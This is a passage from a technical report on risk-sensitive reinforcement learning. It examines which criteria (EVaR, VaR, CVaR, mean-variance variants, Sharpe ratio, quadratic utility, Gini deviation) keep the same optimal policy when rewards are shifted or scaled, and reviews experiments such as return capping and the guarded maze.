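P(G ≤ z) ≤ exp(βz) E[exp(−βG)].

Set the right-hand side equal to α and solve for z. The answer is z = ρ_β(G) + (1/β) log α, so the return is at or below this level with probability at most α. Each β gives a different level, and EVaR is the highest that any β can guarantee:

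EVaR_α(G) = sup over β > 0 of { ρ_β(G) + (1/β) log α }.

The supremum (sup) is the maximum, or the limiting value if no single β reaches it. To see what a shift and a scaling do, substitute the entropic identities ρ_β(G + c) = ρ_β(G) + c and ρ_β(kG) = kρ_{kβ}(G):

EVaR_α(kG + c) = sup over β of { c + kρ_{kβ}(G) + (1/β) log α }

= c + k · sup over β of { ρ_{kβ}(G) + (1/(kβ)) log α }

= c + k · sup over θ of { ρ_θ(G) + (1/θ) log α }

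= k EVaR_α(G) + c,

where θ = kβ. As β runs over all positive numbers, so does θ, and the supremum is the same. Maximising over β absorbs the scaling.

For the coin flip at α = 3/4, the best β is about 0.605 and the score is 0.42. Dividing the rewards by 10 raises the best β to 6.05 and lowers the score to 0.042. The maximisation makes the adjustment to β that the designer of an entropic agent has to make by hand. The certain option scores 1 before the change and 0.1 after it, so it is preferred both times.

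EVaR is more cautious than CVaR at the same α. At α = 3/4, CVaR would give the flip a score of 1. EVaR limits the adversary to a relative entropy of log(1/α), which at this α lets it raise the chance of a 0 to 0.86. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* recommends EVaR partly because the β of entropic risk is hard to interpret. It also warns that the supremum may not be reached at any β, even when the return has only a few possible values. This happens in the running example at α = 1/2, where the flip's score approaches 0, and the certain option's approaches 1, only as β grows without limit.

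The exact identity can fail in a program that searches a fixed range of β. *Risk-averse Total-reward Reinforcement Learning*, by Su, Hau and colleagues, learns separate action values for each β. Suppose a program searches only up to β = 1, with α = 3/4. With the original rewards, the certain option scores 0.712 and the flip scores 0.421. After the rewards are divided by 10, the best values of β lie outside the range. The certain option then scores −0.188 and the flip −0.149, so the program picks the flip. To keep the original choice, the designer has to extend the range to β = 10.

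### VaR tolerates any increasing function of the return

VaR tolerates far more than shifts and scalings. Let f be a continuous, strictly increasing function, such as a cube or an exponential. Applying f to every return keeps the outcomes in the same order, so the outcome at the α-quantile stays there:

VaR_α(f(G)) = f(VaR_α(G)).

Since f is increasing, the change preserves the ranking of policies by VaR, so the optimal policy stays the same. *An Axiomatization of Quantiles on the Domain of Distribution Functions* (Chambers, 2009) shows that quantiles are the only criteria that have this property, respect first-order dominance (never preferring a return that is less likely to exceed every level) and satisfy a technical continuity condition.

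*Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (Xia and Pan, 2025) gives an algorithm that shows why. For a given target λ, an inner problem finds the policy with the lowest probability of a return below λ, and an outer problem searches for the right λ. A return G falls below λ exactly when f(G) falls below f(λ), so the inner problem for λ before the change is the same as the inner problem for f(λ) after it.

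CVaR doesn't have this property, because it averages the outcomes in the tail and so depends on the distances between them. At α = 0.8, the coin flip has a CVaR of 1.125, which is higher than the certain option's 1. If we take the square root of every return, the flip gives 0 or 1.73 and its CVaR falls to 0.65, while the certain option's stays at 1. VaR ranks the flip higher both times, by 3 to 1 and then by 1.73 to 1.

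VaR's tolerance has a drawback, because a criterion that ignores distances between outcomes also ignores how bad the worst ones are. If the flip paid −1,000 instead of 0, its VaR at α = 0.8 would still be 3, and the agent would still choose it.

The invariance applies to functions of the whole return, not to functions of each step's reward. For example, in a two-step task with γ = 1, a policy that collects 2 and 2 beats one that collects 3 and 0, by 4 to 3. Squaring the total return gives 16 and 9, which keeps the order. Squaring each reward gives 4 + 4 = 8 and 9 + 0 = 9, which reverses it. The example is deterministic, so the reversal occurs under every criterion in this report, including VaR and expected return. Clipping, which cuts each reward off at a fixed limit, can also reverse the order. With a limit of 1, a single reward of 5 counts as 1 and loses to three rewards of 1.

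A designer who wants f(G) as the return can still split it into per-step rewards. If R_t is the total original reward through step t, with a total of 0 before the first step, the new reward at step t is f(R_t) − f(R_{t−1}). The intermediate terms cancel, so the new rewards add up to f(G) − f(0). In the example, the first policy receives 4 and then 12, and the second receives 9 and then 0. With γ below 1, R_t is the discounted total so far, and the designer divides the new reward at step t by γᵗ. In both cases, the new reward depends on the accumulated total, so the agent needs to keep track of it.

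### Capping returns

In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) use this kind of reward to train CVaR agents. To cap each return G at C, they give a reward of min(R_t, C) − min(R_{t−1}, C) at each step, where R_t is the return accumulated through step t. If C is negative, these rewards add up to min(G, C) − C. The extra −C is the same for every trajectory, so it doesn't change the optimal policy.

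They do this for efficiency. The standard CVaR policy gradient learns only from the worst fraction α of trajectories, so at α = 0.05 it discards 95% of the data, including the best runs, which may be good because the agent did something right. The gradient also vanishes if all the returns in the tail are equal. Capping lets the learner use every trajectory.

To see why a cap can be harmless, let π* be a policy with the highest CVaR, let v be its VaR, and let C be at least v. The following derivation uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Capping never raises a return, so by monotonicity no policy's CVaR goes up. For π*, putting η = v into the formula gives

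CVaR_α(min(G, C)) ≥ v − (1/α) E[(v − min(G, C))₊] = v − (1/α) E[(v − G)₊] = CVaR_α(G).

The first equality holds because the cap changes only returns above C, and those have no shortfall below v before or after the change. π*'s score is therefore unchanged and no other policy's score rises, so π* is still optimal. Any policy optimal after capping was also optimal before it.

Capping can shrink the set of optimal policies, however. At α = 1/2, a gamble that pays 0 with probability 1/4 and 2 otherwise has a CVaR of 1, the same as a certain payoff of 1. Capping payoffs at 1, the VaR of the certain option, lowers the gamble's CVaR to 0.5. To keep every optimal policy optimal, the cap must be at least as high as the largest VaR among them. The cap can also change the order of the other policies, because the CVaR of any policy with a VaR above the cap may fall.

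A cap that preserves the CVaR optimum can change the risk-neutral one. In the running example at α = 1/2, the CVaR-optimal choice is the certain 1, and v = 1. With a cap of 1, the flip pays 0 or 1 and has a mean of 0.5, so a risk-neutral agent switches from the flip to the certain option.

Mead and colleagues turn this effect to their advantage. They prove that if C is exactly v, any policy that maximises the *expected* capped return is optimal for CVaR. This too follows from the formula. Since min(G, C) = C − (C − G)₊, and the formula with η = C gives E[(C − G)₊] ≥ α(C − CVaR_α(G)),

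E[min(G, C)] ≤ (1 − α)C + α CVaR_α(G).

The two sides are equal for π* with C = v, because v is the best threshold in the formula. No other policy can have a higher right-hand side, so π* maximises the expected capped return, and any policy with the same expected capped return has the same CVaR. An ordinary learning algorithm that maximises expected return can then solve the CVaR problem.

This objective needs a more accurate cap than the CVaR of capped returns does. In the running example, a cap of 2.5 gives the flip a mean of 1.25, so the learner picks it, although the CVaR of the capped returns is still higher for the certain option. A cap that is too low can cause a different error. If a gamble pays 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise, its CVaR at α = 1/2 is 8, above the certain option's 1. With a cap of 1, the gamble's mean is 0.9, so the learner prefers the certain option.

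The algorithm moves the cap gradually towards the VaR of the current policy, since v is unknown before training. It also sets a minimum cap, because a cap that starts too low would give every trajectory the same return. Mead and colleagues note that the CVaR of any policy is a valid minimum, because it can't exceed the CVaR of π*, which can't exceed v. The cap has units of reward, so a designer who changes the rewards to kG + c must also change the cap to kC + c.

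Mead and colleagues compared capping with the standard CVaR gradient (CVaR-PG) and a version built on the widely used PPO learning algorithm (CVaR-PPO), both of which discard trajectories. One test was a betting game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything every time maximises expected return but loses all 16 tokens in 74% of games. At α = 0.2, CVaR-PG learned to bet nothing, and capping outperformed both other methods.

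The largest difference was in a maze where a short route to the goal passes a guard. The agent loses 1 per step and receives 16 at the goal. The guard is present 20% of the time, and passing it then brings a random penalty that averages 32. At α = 0.05, the agent should take the longer route. All six capping runs learned to do so, compared with two of six for CVaR-PPO and none for CVaR-PG, which never learned to reach the goal. In a simpler grid version with α = 0.2, CVaR-PPO also found the best route, but capping needed about half as many steps of experience. In a driving task with α = 0.05, capping and CVaR-PPO performed about equally well, except that two of the eight CVaR-PPO runs failed to reach the goal. Mead and colleagues left those two runs out of their main plot, which makes CVaR-PPO look better than it was.

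The agent sometimes learned better with a cap other than the theoretically correct one. In both mazes, when the minimum cap was the VaR of the optimal policy (−3.7 and −4), the agent settled on the short route past the guard. Much lower minimums, −151 and −90, worked better, probably because the length of the route then made no difference to the agent's objective early in training, so it explored more. The low minimum was unreliable on a modified Lunar Lander task, where landing on the right brings a bonus of 70 plus noise with a standard deviation of 100. The best results on that task came from a minimum of 200, the CVaR of the risk-neutral policy, but learning that policy takes 400,000 steps of experience.

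Muni and colleagues call capping a heuristic. The term fits the training procedure, which relies on a guessed cap and is sensitive to that guess, better than it fits the theorem, which is exact when the cap is right. With six or eight runs per task, the experiments are good evidence that capping helps with the guarded maze, but weaker evidence about how it compares in general.

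## Which changes does mean-variance tolerate, and does it depend on the version?

The changes that mean-variance tolerates depend on the version, because researchers use the name for several criteria that combine the mean and variance of the return in different ways. The table lists the versions that depend only on the return. Its last column gives the adjustment that keeps the same policies optimal when every return G becomes kG + c, with k positive. SD[G] is the standard deviation of G.

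| Version | Tolerates shifts | Tolerates scaling | Adjustment for kG + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| E[G] − λ Var[G] | Yes | No | Divide λ by k |
| Highest E[G] with Var[G] at most L | Yes | No | Multiply L by k² |
| Lowest Var[G] with E[G] equal to m | No | No | Replace m by km + c |
| E[G]/SD[G] | No | Yes | Subtract c from the mean |
| E[G − (b/2)G²] | No | No | Replace b by b/(k + bc) |
| E[G] − λ SD[G] | Yes | Yes | None |

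### Penalising the variance

E[G] − λ Var[G] tolerates shifts but not scaling. A shift changes the mean and not the variance, while scaling multiplies the mean by k and the variance by k²:

E[kG + c] − λ Var[kG + c] = k( E[G] − kλ Var[G] ) + c.

An agent with parameter λ therefore ranks policies under the scaled rewards the same way an agent with parameter kλ ranks them under the original rewards. Dividing λ by k restores the original ranking. Like β in entropic risk, λ has units of 1/reward.

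In the running example at λ = 0.5, the certain 1 scores 1 and the coin flip scores 0.375. Adding 10 to both returns raises the scores to 11 and 10.375, so the certain option is still better. Dividing the original rewards by 10 makes the flip better, with a score of 0.139 against 0.1. If we also raise λ to 5, the certain option is better again, with 0.1 against 0.0375.

Scaling has a more predictable effect here than under entropic risk, where the optimum can switch to another option and back. Suppose π is optimal at λ and π′ is optimal at a larger λ′. Then π scores at least as high as π′ at λ, and π′ scores at least as high as π at λ′. Adding the two inequalities gives (λ′ − λ)(Var_π − Var_π′) ≥ 0. Scaling the rewards up with λ fixed is equivalent to raising λ, so the new optimal policy never has a higher variance or mean, in the original units, than the old one.

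Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, warn that a lower variance isn't always safer, because an agent that has received unexpectedly large rewards may seek losses afterwards to keep the variance small. In one of their examples, the first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent can then take a further 1. Always taking it gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while taking it only after a 0 gives a certain total of 1. With λ = 0.5, always taking it scores 1.375, against 1 for the other policy. If the designer multiplies the rewards by 10, always taking it scores only 2.5, against 10 for the other policy, so the agent turns down a further 10 after a first reward of 10.

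This version also tolerates independent noise, which can change the optimum under CVaR. Variances of independent quantities add, so the noise changes every policy's score by the same amount. In the running example, adding +10 or −10 on an unrelated coin flip lowers both scores by 50, to −49 for the certain option and −49.625 for the flip option.

### Limits and targets

A designer may set a limit L on the variance and maximise the mean within it. Shifts don't change the optimal policy, but scaling the rewards by k requires changing the limit to k²L. With a limit of 1 in the running example, the agent can't always flip, because the flip's variance is 2.25. Its best policy is to flip with probability 0.417, which brings the variance to the limit and gives a mean of 1.21. Randomising never helps when the variance is a penalty, but Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it can help under a limit. If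 the designer divides the rewards by 10 but leaves the limit at 1 instead of lowering it to 0.01, the agent always flips.

Another option is to fix the mean and minimise the variance. Xia (2017), in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, does this with a separate target mean for each starting state. The targets have units of reward, so they have to change from m to km + c. Otherwise, there may be no policy that meets them. In the running example, a target of 1.5 selects the flip, but after a shift of 10 every policy has a mean between 11 and 11.5.

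The limit L on the variance can also be soft. *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and Whiteson, 2020) describes an earlier method that subtracts λ times the square of the amount by which the variance exceeds L. If the designer multiplies the rewards by k, L has to be multiplied by k². The squared excess is then multiplied by k⁴ and the mean by k, so λ has to be divided by k³. For example, dividing the rewards by 10 requires a λ 1,000 times as large. The paper also describes a method that learns λ, so the designer has to adjust only L.

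A variance limit of zero needs no adjustment when rewards are scaled. But Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that deciding whether a zero-variance policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. In their proof, the episode either ends at once with a return of 0 or passes through n states, and in each state the agent chooses whether to gain or lose a given whole number. The variance can be zero only if the agent can make the gains and losses cancel, which means splitting the n numbers into two groups with equal sums, a well-known hard problem.

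### The ratio of mean to standard deviation

The ratio E[G]/SD[G], often called the Sharpe ratio, tolerates scaling by a positive constant because the mean and standard deviation are multiplied by the same amount. A shift changes only the mean, so it can reverse the ranking. Suppose policy A's return has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and policy B's has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4. A has the higher ratio, 2 compared with 1.5. If 1 is subtracted from every return, B has the higher ratio, 1.25 compared with 1.

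In finance, the ratio's numerator is usually the mean minus a benchmark f, such as the return on a safe asset. Changing G to kG + c leaves the ranking under (E[G] − f)/SD[G] the same if the designer also replaces f with kf + c.

Shifts that make the mean negative are especially risky. If two options both have a mean of 2 and their standard deviations are 1 and 4, their ratios are 2 and 0.5, so the agent prefers the steadier one. Subtracting 3 from both changes the ratios to −1 and −0.25, so the agent now prefers the more variable one. The ratio also breaks down when a return is guaranteed, because even a guaranteed 0.01 has an infinite ratio and beats the coin flip, whose ratio is 1.

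*Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an algorithm that uses a trial value of the ratio as a penalty weight, finds the best policy for that weight, and replaces the trial value with the ratio of the new policy. The algorithm repeats these steps until the value stops changing.

### Quadratic utility

Expected quadratic utility, E[G − (b/2)G²], also depends only on the mean and variance, because E[G²] = Var[G] + E[G]². Shifting or scaling the rewards can change its optimal policy. With b = 0.2, the coin flip scores 1.05 and the certain 1 scores 0.9. Adding 2 to every return puts the certain option ahead, 2.1 to 2.05. Doubling the original rewards also puts it ahead, 1.6 to 1.2.

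The claim that "mean-variance tolerates neither shifts nor scaling" is true of quadratic utility but not of E[G] − λ Var[G], which tolerates shifts.

The shift matters because a quadratic-utility agent becomes more risk-averse as it gets richer. Its risk aversion at wealth x, measured as for entropic risk, is b/(1 − bx), which rises from 0.2 at a wealth of 0 to 0.33 at a wealth of 2. Utility peaks at x = 1/b, which is 5 here, and beyond that the agent prefers less reward to more. Replacing b by b/(1 + bc) after a shift of c corrects for this, as long as 1 + bc is positive. For a shift of 2, the new b is 1/7, and the flip again scores higher, at 2.46 to 2.36.

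The two criteria are closely related. Since the variance is the smallest value of E[(G − y)²] over all numbers y,

E[G] − λ Var[G] = max over y of E[ G − λ(G − y)² ].

Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, call y the pseudo mean. For a fixed y, the agent faces an ordinary expected-reward problem, provided its state includes the reward accumulated so far. Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy and updating y, and converges to a local optimum.

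Expanding the square shows that, for a fixed y with 1 + 2λy positive, the problem is the same as maximising expected quadratic utility with b = 2λ/(1 + 2λy). In the running example with λ = 0.5, the best y is 1, so b = 0.5. After a shift of 10, the best y is 11 and b falls to 0.083, as the correction formula requires. Maximising over y therefore compensates for the shift, just as EVaR's maximisation over β compensates for scaling. If a program searches a fixed range of y, a shift can change the policy it finds unless the designer shifts the range too.

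### The variance of individual rewards

The variance of the return is hard to optimise, and its policy gradient contains squared returns, which make it noisy. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, measure the variance of individual rewards instead. Pick a step at random, with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ for step t, and let R be the reward at that step. The criterion is E[R] − λ Var[R]. Its mean term is (1 − γ)E[G], and its variance term bounds the variance of the return:

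Var[G] ≤ Var[R]/(1 − γ)².

They chose the per-step variance partly because it satisfies a simple recursion, but they also argue that it captures a risk that the variance of the return misses. A trading desk that has to report daily results cares about swings even if they cancel out by the end of the year. They give an example with two loops that have the same certain return, where the rewards in one loop swing ten times as widely as in the other. Return variance is zero for both, so a mean-variance agent accepts the wider swings for any gain in return, however small, while an agent using the per-step criterion can reject them.

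Under this criterion, the optimal policy stays the same if the designer adds the same constant to every reward in a task that never ends, or multiplies every reward by k and divides λ by k. The earlier rule that a change is harmless if it leaves every trajectory's return the same doesn't apply, because this criterion is not a function of the return. Moving reward from one step to another can change Var[R] without changing G.

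Potential-based shaping moves reward between steps, so it can change the optimum. The following derived example uses γ = 1/2 and λ = 0.2. An agent chooses between two two-step routes and receives no reward afterwards. The plain route gives rewards of 2 and 2, for a return of 3. The rich route gives rewards of 2 and 4, for a return of 4. The state in the middle of the rich route has a potential of −4, and every other state has a potential of 0. Shaping adds γ(−4) = −2 to the reward for entering that middle state and +4 to the reward for leaving it, so the rich route now gives rewards of 0 and 8. Its return is still 4.

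| Route | Rewards | Return | E[R] | Var[R] | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2, 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| Rich, before shaping | 2, 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Rich, after shaping | 0, 8 | 4 | 2 | 12 | −0.4 |

Shaping makes the agent switch to the plain route, although all returns are certain and unchanged. Under any criterion that depends on the return and prefers a certain 4 to a certain 3, the agent would keep the rich route.

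There is a safe way to add shaping in the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues. They use the same maximisation over y as above, applied to R, which gives the modified reward

r̂ = r − λr² + 2λry.

The algorithm sets y to the mean per-step reward of the current policy, finds the policy with the highest expected return under r̂, and repeats. With y fixed, finding that policy is an ordinary expected-return problem, so adding potential-based shaping to r̂ leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Adding it to r, before the squaring, changes the objective. The designer also has to compute y from the unshaped rewards.

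### A larger goal reward

*An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how methods based on either kind of variance respond to a simple change in the rewards. The agent crosses a 6 × 6 maze to a goal and receives −1 per step. The shortest path passes through a red cell, where the reward is −15, −1 or 13 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The cell's mean reward is still −1, but it makes the path's return random. A slightly longer path avoids the red cell and has a certain return.

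On the safe path, the agent takes ten steps with a reward of −1 each and then receives the goal reward g. If the eleven rewards are weighted equally, the per-step variance is (10 + g²)/11 − ((g − 10)/11)². This is 10 at g = 10, about 36.4 at g = 20 and about 139 at g = 40, while the variance of the return is zero in all three cases.

Luo and colleagues trained agents with g = 20 and then with g = 40:

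| Method | What it penalises | Goal reward 20 | Goal reward 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mean-variance gradient (MVO) | Return variance | Learned well | Failed to reach the goal |
| Tamar and colleagues' soft limit | Return variance | Failed to reach the goal | Failed to reach the goal |
| MVP, which uses a version of y | Return variance | Took the safe path much less often than the Gini method | Did worse |
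| MVPI, from Zhang and colleagues | Per-step variance | Found the safe path | Failed |
| Mean-Gini | Gini deviation, defined below | Found the safe path | Found the safe path |

For the per-step method, raising the goal reward from 20 to 40 changed the optimal policy. Luo and colleagues calculate the modified rewards at the start of training, with λ = 0.2. A goal reward of 20 becomes −60.7, which is still better than collecting −1 per step for the full 100 steps. A goal reward of 40 becomes −281.5, so the best policy avoids the goal.

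A direct calculation of E[R] − λ Var[R] shows that the optimum itself changes, so this is not just a poor start. With γ = 0.999, zero reward after the episode ends, and scores multiplied by 1,000 for legibility, the safe path scores −71 at a goal reward of g = 20 and −289 at g = 40. Wandering until time runs out scores −112 in both cases. The optimum switches from reaching the goal to avoiding it at about g = 25.

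Increasing the goal reward did not change the optimal policy for the methods that penalise return variance, because it adds nearly the same amount to every trajectory that reaches the goal and the safe path's return remains certain. These methods still failed to learn that policy. Luo and colleagues attribute the failure to the squared return in the gradient, which grows quickly with the size of the returns.

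Because the variance tolerates shifts, there is an exact way to remove much of that term. Let ω be the gradient of the log-probability of a trajectory, whose mean is zero. Then

∇Var[G] = E[G²ω] − 2E[G]·E[Gω] = E[(G − E[G])²ω].

On the safe path at g = 40, G² is nearly 900, but (G − E[G])² is 0. The direct method in the experiment estimated the uncentred terms separately, so the result doesn't show that a centred version would fail. Centring requires an estimate of E[G] from separate trajectories to avoid bias.

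The objective also makes learning harder because succeeding more often can lower an agent's score. Suppose an agent reaches the goal with probability p, and runs that reach it return D more than runs that don't. Relative to never reaching the goal, the agent's score is pD − λD²p(1 − p), which falls as p rises until p = ½(1 − 1/(λD)). In the maze at λ = 1, D is over 100, so an agent that succeeds less than about half the time raises its score by succeeding less often. This effect is nearly the same at both goal rewards, so it doesn't explain why the larger one hurt.

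Luo and colleagues also used a version of Lunar Lander in which landing on the right adds noise with a standard deviation of 90. All four variance-based methods failed to learn a reasonable policy. MVP learned to land partway through training and then lost the ability. The Gini method earned about as much as a risk-neutral learner and landed on the left more often.

Here it's harder to tell whether the optimum changed or the agent failed to learn it. With λ = 0.2, the per-step method turns the reward of 100 for a successful landing into roughly −1,900, so its optimum probably changed. The direct method used λ = 0.4, so noise with a variance of 8,100 lowers its objective by 3,240, compared with about 30 for the Gini method. Even an agent that always landed on the left would lose 160 points if its returns had a standard deviation of 20, so not landing may have been better under that objective.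 Matching the Gini penalty would have required a λ of about 0.004, but the smallest value tried for the direct method was 0.4.

Per-step variance did better on simulated robots, where reward arrives at every step instead of mostly at the end. Zhang and colleagues found that their method outperformed several earlier mean-variance methods on these tasks. Luo and colleagues found that it learned to avoid noisy regions in all three of their robot tasks, but failed when they made the noise shrink as the robot moved forward, so that the robot had to cross the noisy region to reduce its risk.

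### Replacing variance with Gini deviation

Gini deviation is half the expected distance between two independent returns of the same policy:

GD[G] = ½ E|G₁ − G₂|.

Variance is half the expected squared distance between two independent draws of the return G, and Gini deviation (GD) is half the expected absolute distance. For k > 0, GD[kG + c] = k GD[G], so shifting or scaling the return doesn't change which policy maximizes E[G] − λ GD[G], even with λ fixed. The coin flip has a Gini deviation of 0.75 and scores 1.5 − 0.75λ, so the certain option wins when λ is above 2/3, whatever the unit of reward.

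Luo and colleagues state that variance is always at least √3 times the Gini deviation, but the scaling rule shows that this is incorrect. If we divide the coin flip's rewards by 10, the variance is 0.0225, while √3 times the Gini deviation is 0.13. The inequality holds for the standard deviation, which has the same units as the Gini deviation.

At λ = 1 the criterion, E[G] − GD[G], is the expected value of the worse of two independent attempts, because the lower of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them. For λ between 0 and 1, the criterion is a weighted average of this value and the expected return, and it is one of the coherent spectral measures from the previous section.

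When λ is above 1, a Gini deviation penalty gives the best returns negative weight. At λ = 1.2, which Luo and colleagues used in the maze, an agent prefers a certain 0 to a 5% chance of winning 1 with no risk of loss, because the chance scores −0.007. A variance penalty can cause the same behaviour at any λ if the rewards are large enough, whereas with Gini deviation, whether it can happen depends only on λ.

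*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) follows up on the 2023 method, replacing its biased gradient estimate with an unbiased one and comparing nine measures of spread. Adding a constant to the return changes none of them. Multiplying the rewards by k > 0 multiplies seven of them by k, including Gini deviation, standard deviation, mean absolute deviation from the mean, and CVaR deviation, E[G] − CVaR[G]. It multiplies the other two, variance and semi-variance (which counts only deviations below the mean), by k². Penalising CVaR deviation with weight λ gives the objective (1 − λ)E[G] + λ CVaR[G], a mixture of expected return and CVaR.

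In a maze with four kinds of noise, only variance and semi-variance failed to produce a risk-averse policy. In Lunar Lander, agents trained with Gini deviation, CVaR deviation, mean absolute deviation or semi-standard deviation landed on the left more than 80% of the time. Agents trained with standard deviation did so less than 60% of the time, so linear scaling doesn't guarantee that an agent learns well.

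The comparison is still somewhat unfair to variance, because the researchers chose λ from the same range for every measure, although λ has different units for variance. In the maze, they tried values from 0.1 to 1.5 and chose the lowest, 0.1, for variance under every kind of noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 20, the standard-deviation method's λ of 0.7 gives a penalty of 14 for entering the noisy cell. A variance penalty of the same size needs λ = 0.035, which is below the range they tried.

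## Why do so few criteria tolerate both shifting and scaling?

CVaR tolerates both shifting and scaling, while entropic risk and E[G] − λ Var[G] need a new parameter after scaling. The difference comes from how each criterion treats probabilities. A criterion that averages some utility of the return tolerates both operations only if the utility is linear, which makes the criterion expected return. CVaR avoids this restriction because it is not an average of this kind, but an agent can't in general optimise it by planning backwards one state at a time.

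### Changing the utility and changing the reward

An agent that follows expected-utility theory maximises E[u(G)], where u is an increasing function. Replacing u with au + b, where a is positive, changes every score from E[u(G)] to aE[u(G)] + b and leaves the ranking unchanged. Textbooks describe u as unique up to a positive affine change.

A positive affine change to u leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the same change to the rewards may not. Changing the rewards changes the input to u, so the agent now maximises E[u(kG + c)]. The two changes are equivalent for all k > 0 and c only when u is linear.

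In the running example, an agent chooses between a certain 1 and a fair coin flip for 0 or 3. With u(x) = √x, the certain option has expected utility 1 and the flip 0.866, so the agent takes the certain 1. Replacing u by 10u + 5 gives 15 and 13.66, and the agent still takes the certain 1. Adding 1 to every return with the original u gives √2 = 1.414 for the certain option and (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 for the flip, so the agent switches to the flip.

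### Utilities that tolerate every shift

Suppose that adding a constant c to every return never changes the agent's preferences. Then u(x) and u(x + c), seen as functions of x, describe the same agent, so one must be a positive affine change of the other:

u(x + c) = a(c)u(x) + b(c), with a(c) > 0.

This has to hold for every x and c. Assume that u has a continuous derivative. Differentiating with respect to x gives u′(x + c) = a(c)u′(x), and setting x = 0 gives a(c) = u′(c)/u′(0). Now write g(x) = u′(x)/u′(0). The equation becomes

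g(x + c) = g(x)g(c).

A continuous positive function that turns sums into products must be an exponential, g(x) = exp(−βx) for some number β. If β = 0, then u′ is constant and u is linear. Otherwise, integrating u′ gives, up to an affine change, u(x) = (1 − exp(−βx))/β, the utility used in entropic risk.

*Special Conditions on Risk Attitudes* (Harvey, 1987) proves that an increasing u must belong to this family, without assuming that u is differentiable or continuous. Pfanzagl proposed the condition in 1959 as the "consistency axiom", and Arrow and Pratt introduced other forms of it. Decision analysts also call the condition the delta property, a term associated with Howard and Matheson, who brought exponential utility to Markov decision processes in 1972.

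Harvey also weakens the condition so that it concerns only gambles that win or lose the same amount h. One can then test it by finding the chance of winning that makes the agent indifferent between the gamble and doing nothing. For an exponential agent, this probability is 1/(1 + exp(−βh)) whatever its wealth, or 73.1% when β = 1 and h = 1. With h = 1, an agent with u(x) = √x needs 70.7% at a wealth of 1 and 50.1% at a wealth of 100.

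The result depends on the agent tolerating every shift. The utility u(x) = x + 0.1 sin(2πx) is increasing and satisfies u(x + 1) = u(x) + 1, so it tolerates shifts by whole numbers, but not a shift of 1/2.

### Utilities that tolerate every scaling

Scaling gives a similar equation, u(kx) = a(k)u(x) + b(k). If all returns are positive, we can write x = exp(y) and v(y) = u(exp(y)), and the equation becomes

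v(y + log k) = a(k)v(y) + b(k).

This is the shift equation again, so v is linear or exponential. Then u(x) is log x or xᵐ/m for some nonzero m, up to an affine change. *Scale or Translation Invariant Additive Preferences* (Skiadas, 2016) proves both this result and the one for shifts in a setting where the utility may also depend on the state of the world.

Someone with logarithmic utility is indifferent between keeping their wealth and a fair coin flip that doubles or halves it. Harvey writes this utility as log(a + x), where a is the initial wealth and x the gain. Scaling the gains is then safe only if a scales by the same factor. With a = 1, the agent in the running example is indifferent, since the certain option scores log 2 and the flip scores ½ log 4 = log 2. If a stays at 1, the agent prefers the certain option when the designer multiplies the rewards by 10, and the flip when the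 designer divides them by 10.

When returns can be negative, the logarithm can't be used, but the agent can use one power function for gains and another for losses. For example, it might count each unit of loss three times. Scaling does not affect this agent's choices, but shifting does. At first it prefers a fair coin flip between 0 and 3, which scores 1.5, to a certain 1. After a shift of −1, the flip gives −1 or 2 and scores −0.5, so the agent prefers the certain option, which now gives 0.

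Only a linear utility tolerates both shifting and scaling. If u tolerates shifts, the measure of risk aversion used for entropic risk, −u″(x)/u′(x), is the same at every x. If u also tolerates scaling on positive returns, the measure is a constant divided by x. Both can be true only if the measure is zero everywhere, so u is linear.

### How CVaR escapes

CVaR tolerates both shifting and scaling but isn't expected return, so it can't be an expected utility for any u. It violates the independence axiom. If an agent prefers gamble G to gamble H, the axiom requires it to still prefer G when a third gamble K replaces each of them with the same probability. Expected utility obeys the axiom because K adds the same amount to both scores.

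At α = 1/2, the CVaR agent prefers the certain 1 to the coin flip, because their CVaRs are 1 and 0. Now a second fair coin decides whether the agent's choice counts. On heads the agent gets 10 whatever it chose, and on tails it gets its chosen option. The certain option now gives 1 or 10 with equal probability, so its worst half averages 1. The flip gives 0 or 3 with probability 1/4 each and 10 otherwise, so its worst half averages 1.5. The agent now prefers the flip, although the options differ only on tails, where they are the same as before.

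As with independent noise, the agent ends up comparing plain averages, here because the 10 fills the better half of the distribution.

Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, built a theory of such agents by replacing the independence axiom with one about combining payments instead of probabilities. The resulting score is linear in money and may be curved in probabilities, the reverse of expected utility. This gives the weighted averages of quantiles discussed in the section on coherent measures.

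Other criteria outside expected utility also tolerate both operations, such as E[G] − λ SD[G]. Safra and Segal, in *Constant Risk Aversion, The Dual Theory, and the Gini Inequality Index*, give the combined property the name constant risk aversion, and work out which formulas follow when it is joined with other axioms. (For an economist describing exponential utility, "constant risk aversion" usually means tolerance of shifts alone.)

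### What backward planning requires

An agent planning by dynamic programming works backwards from the last step, choosing the best action in each state from what can happen afterwards, regardless of how it reached that state. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, asked which criteria this procedure optimises exactly in undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps. To be as generous as possible, they let the algorithm store the whole return distribution for each state, which is more than a practical program can do.

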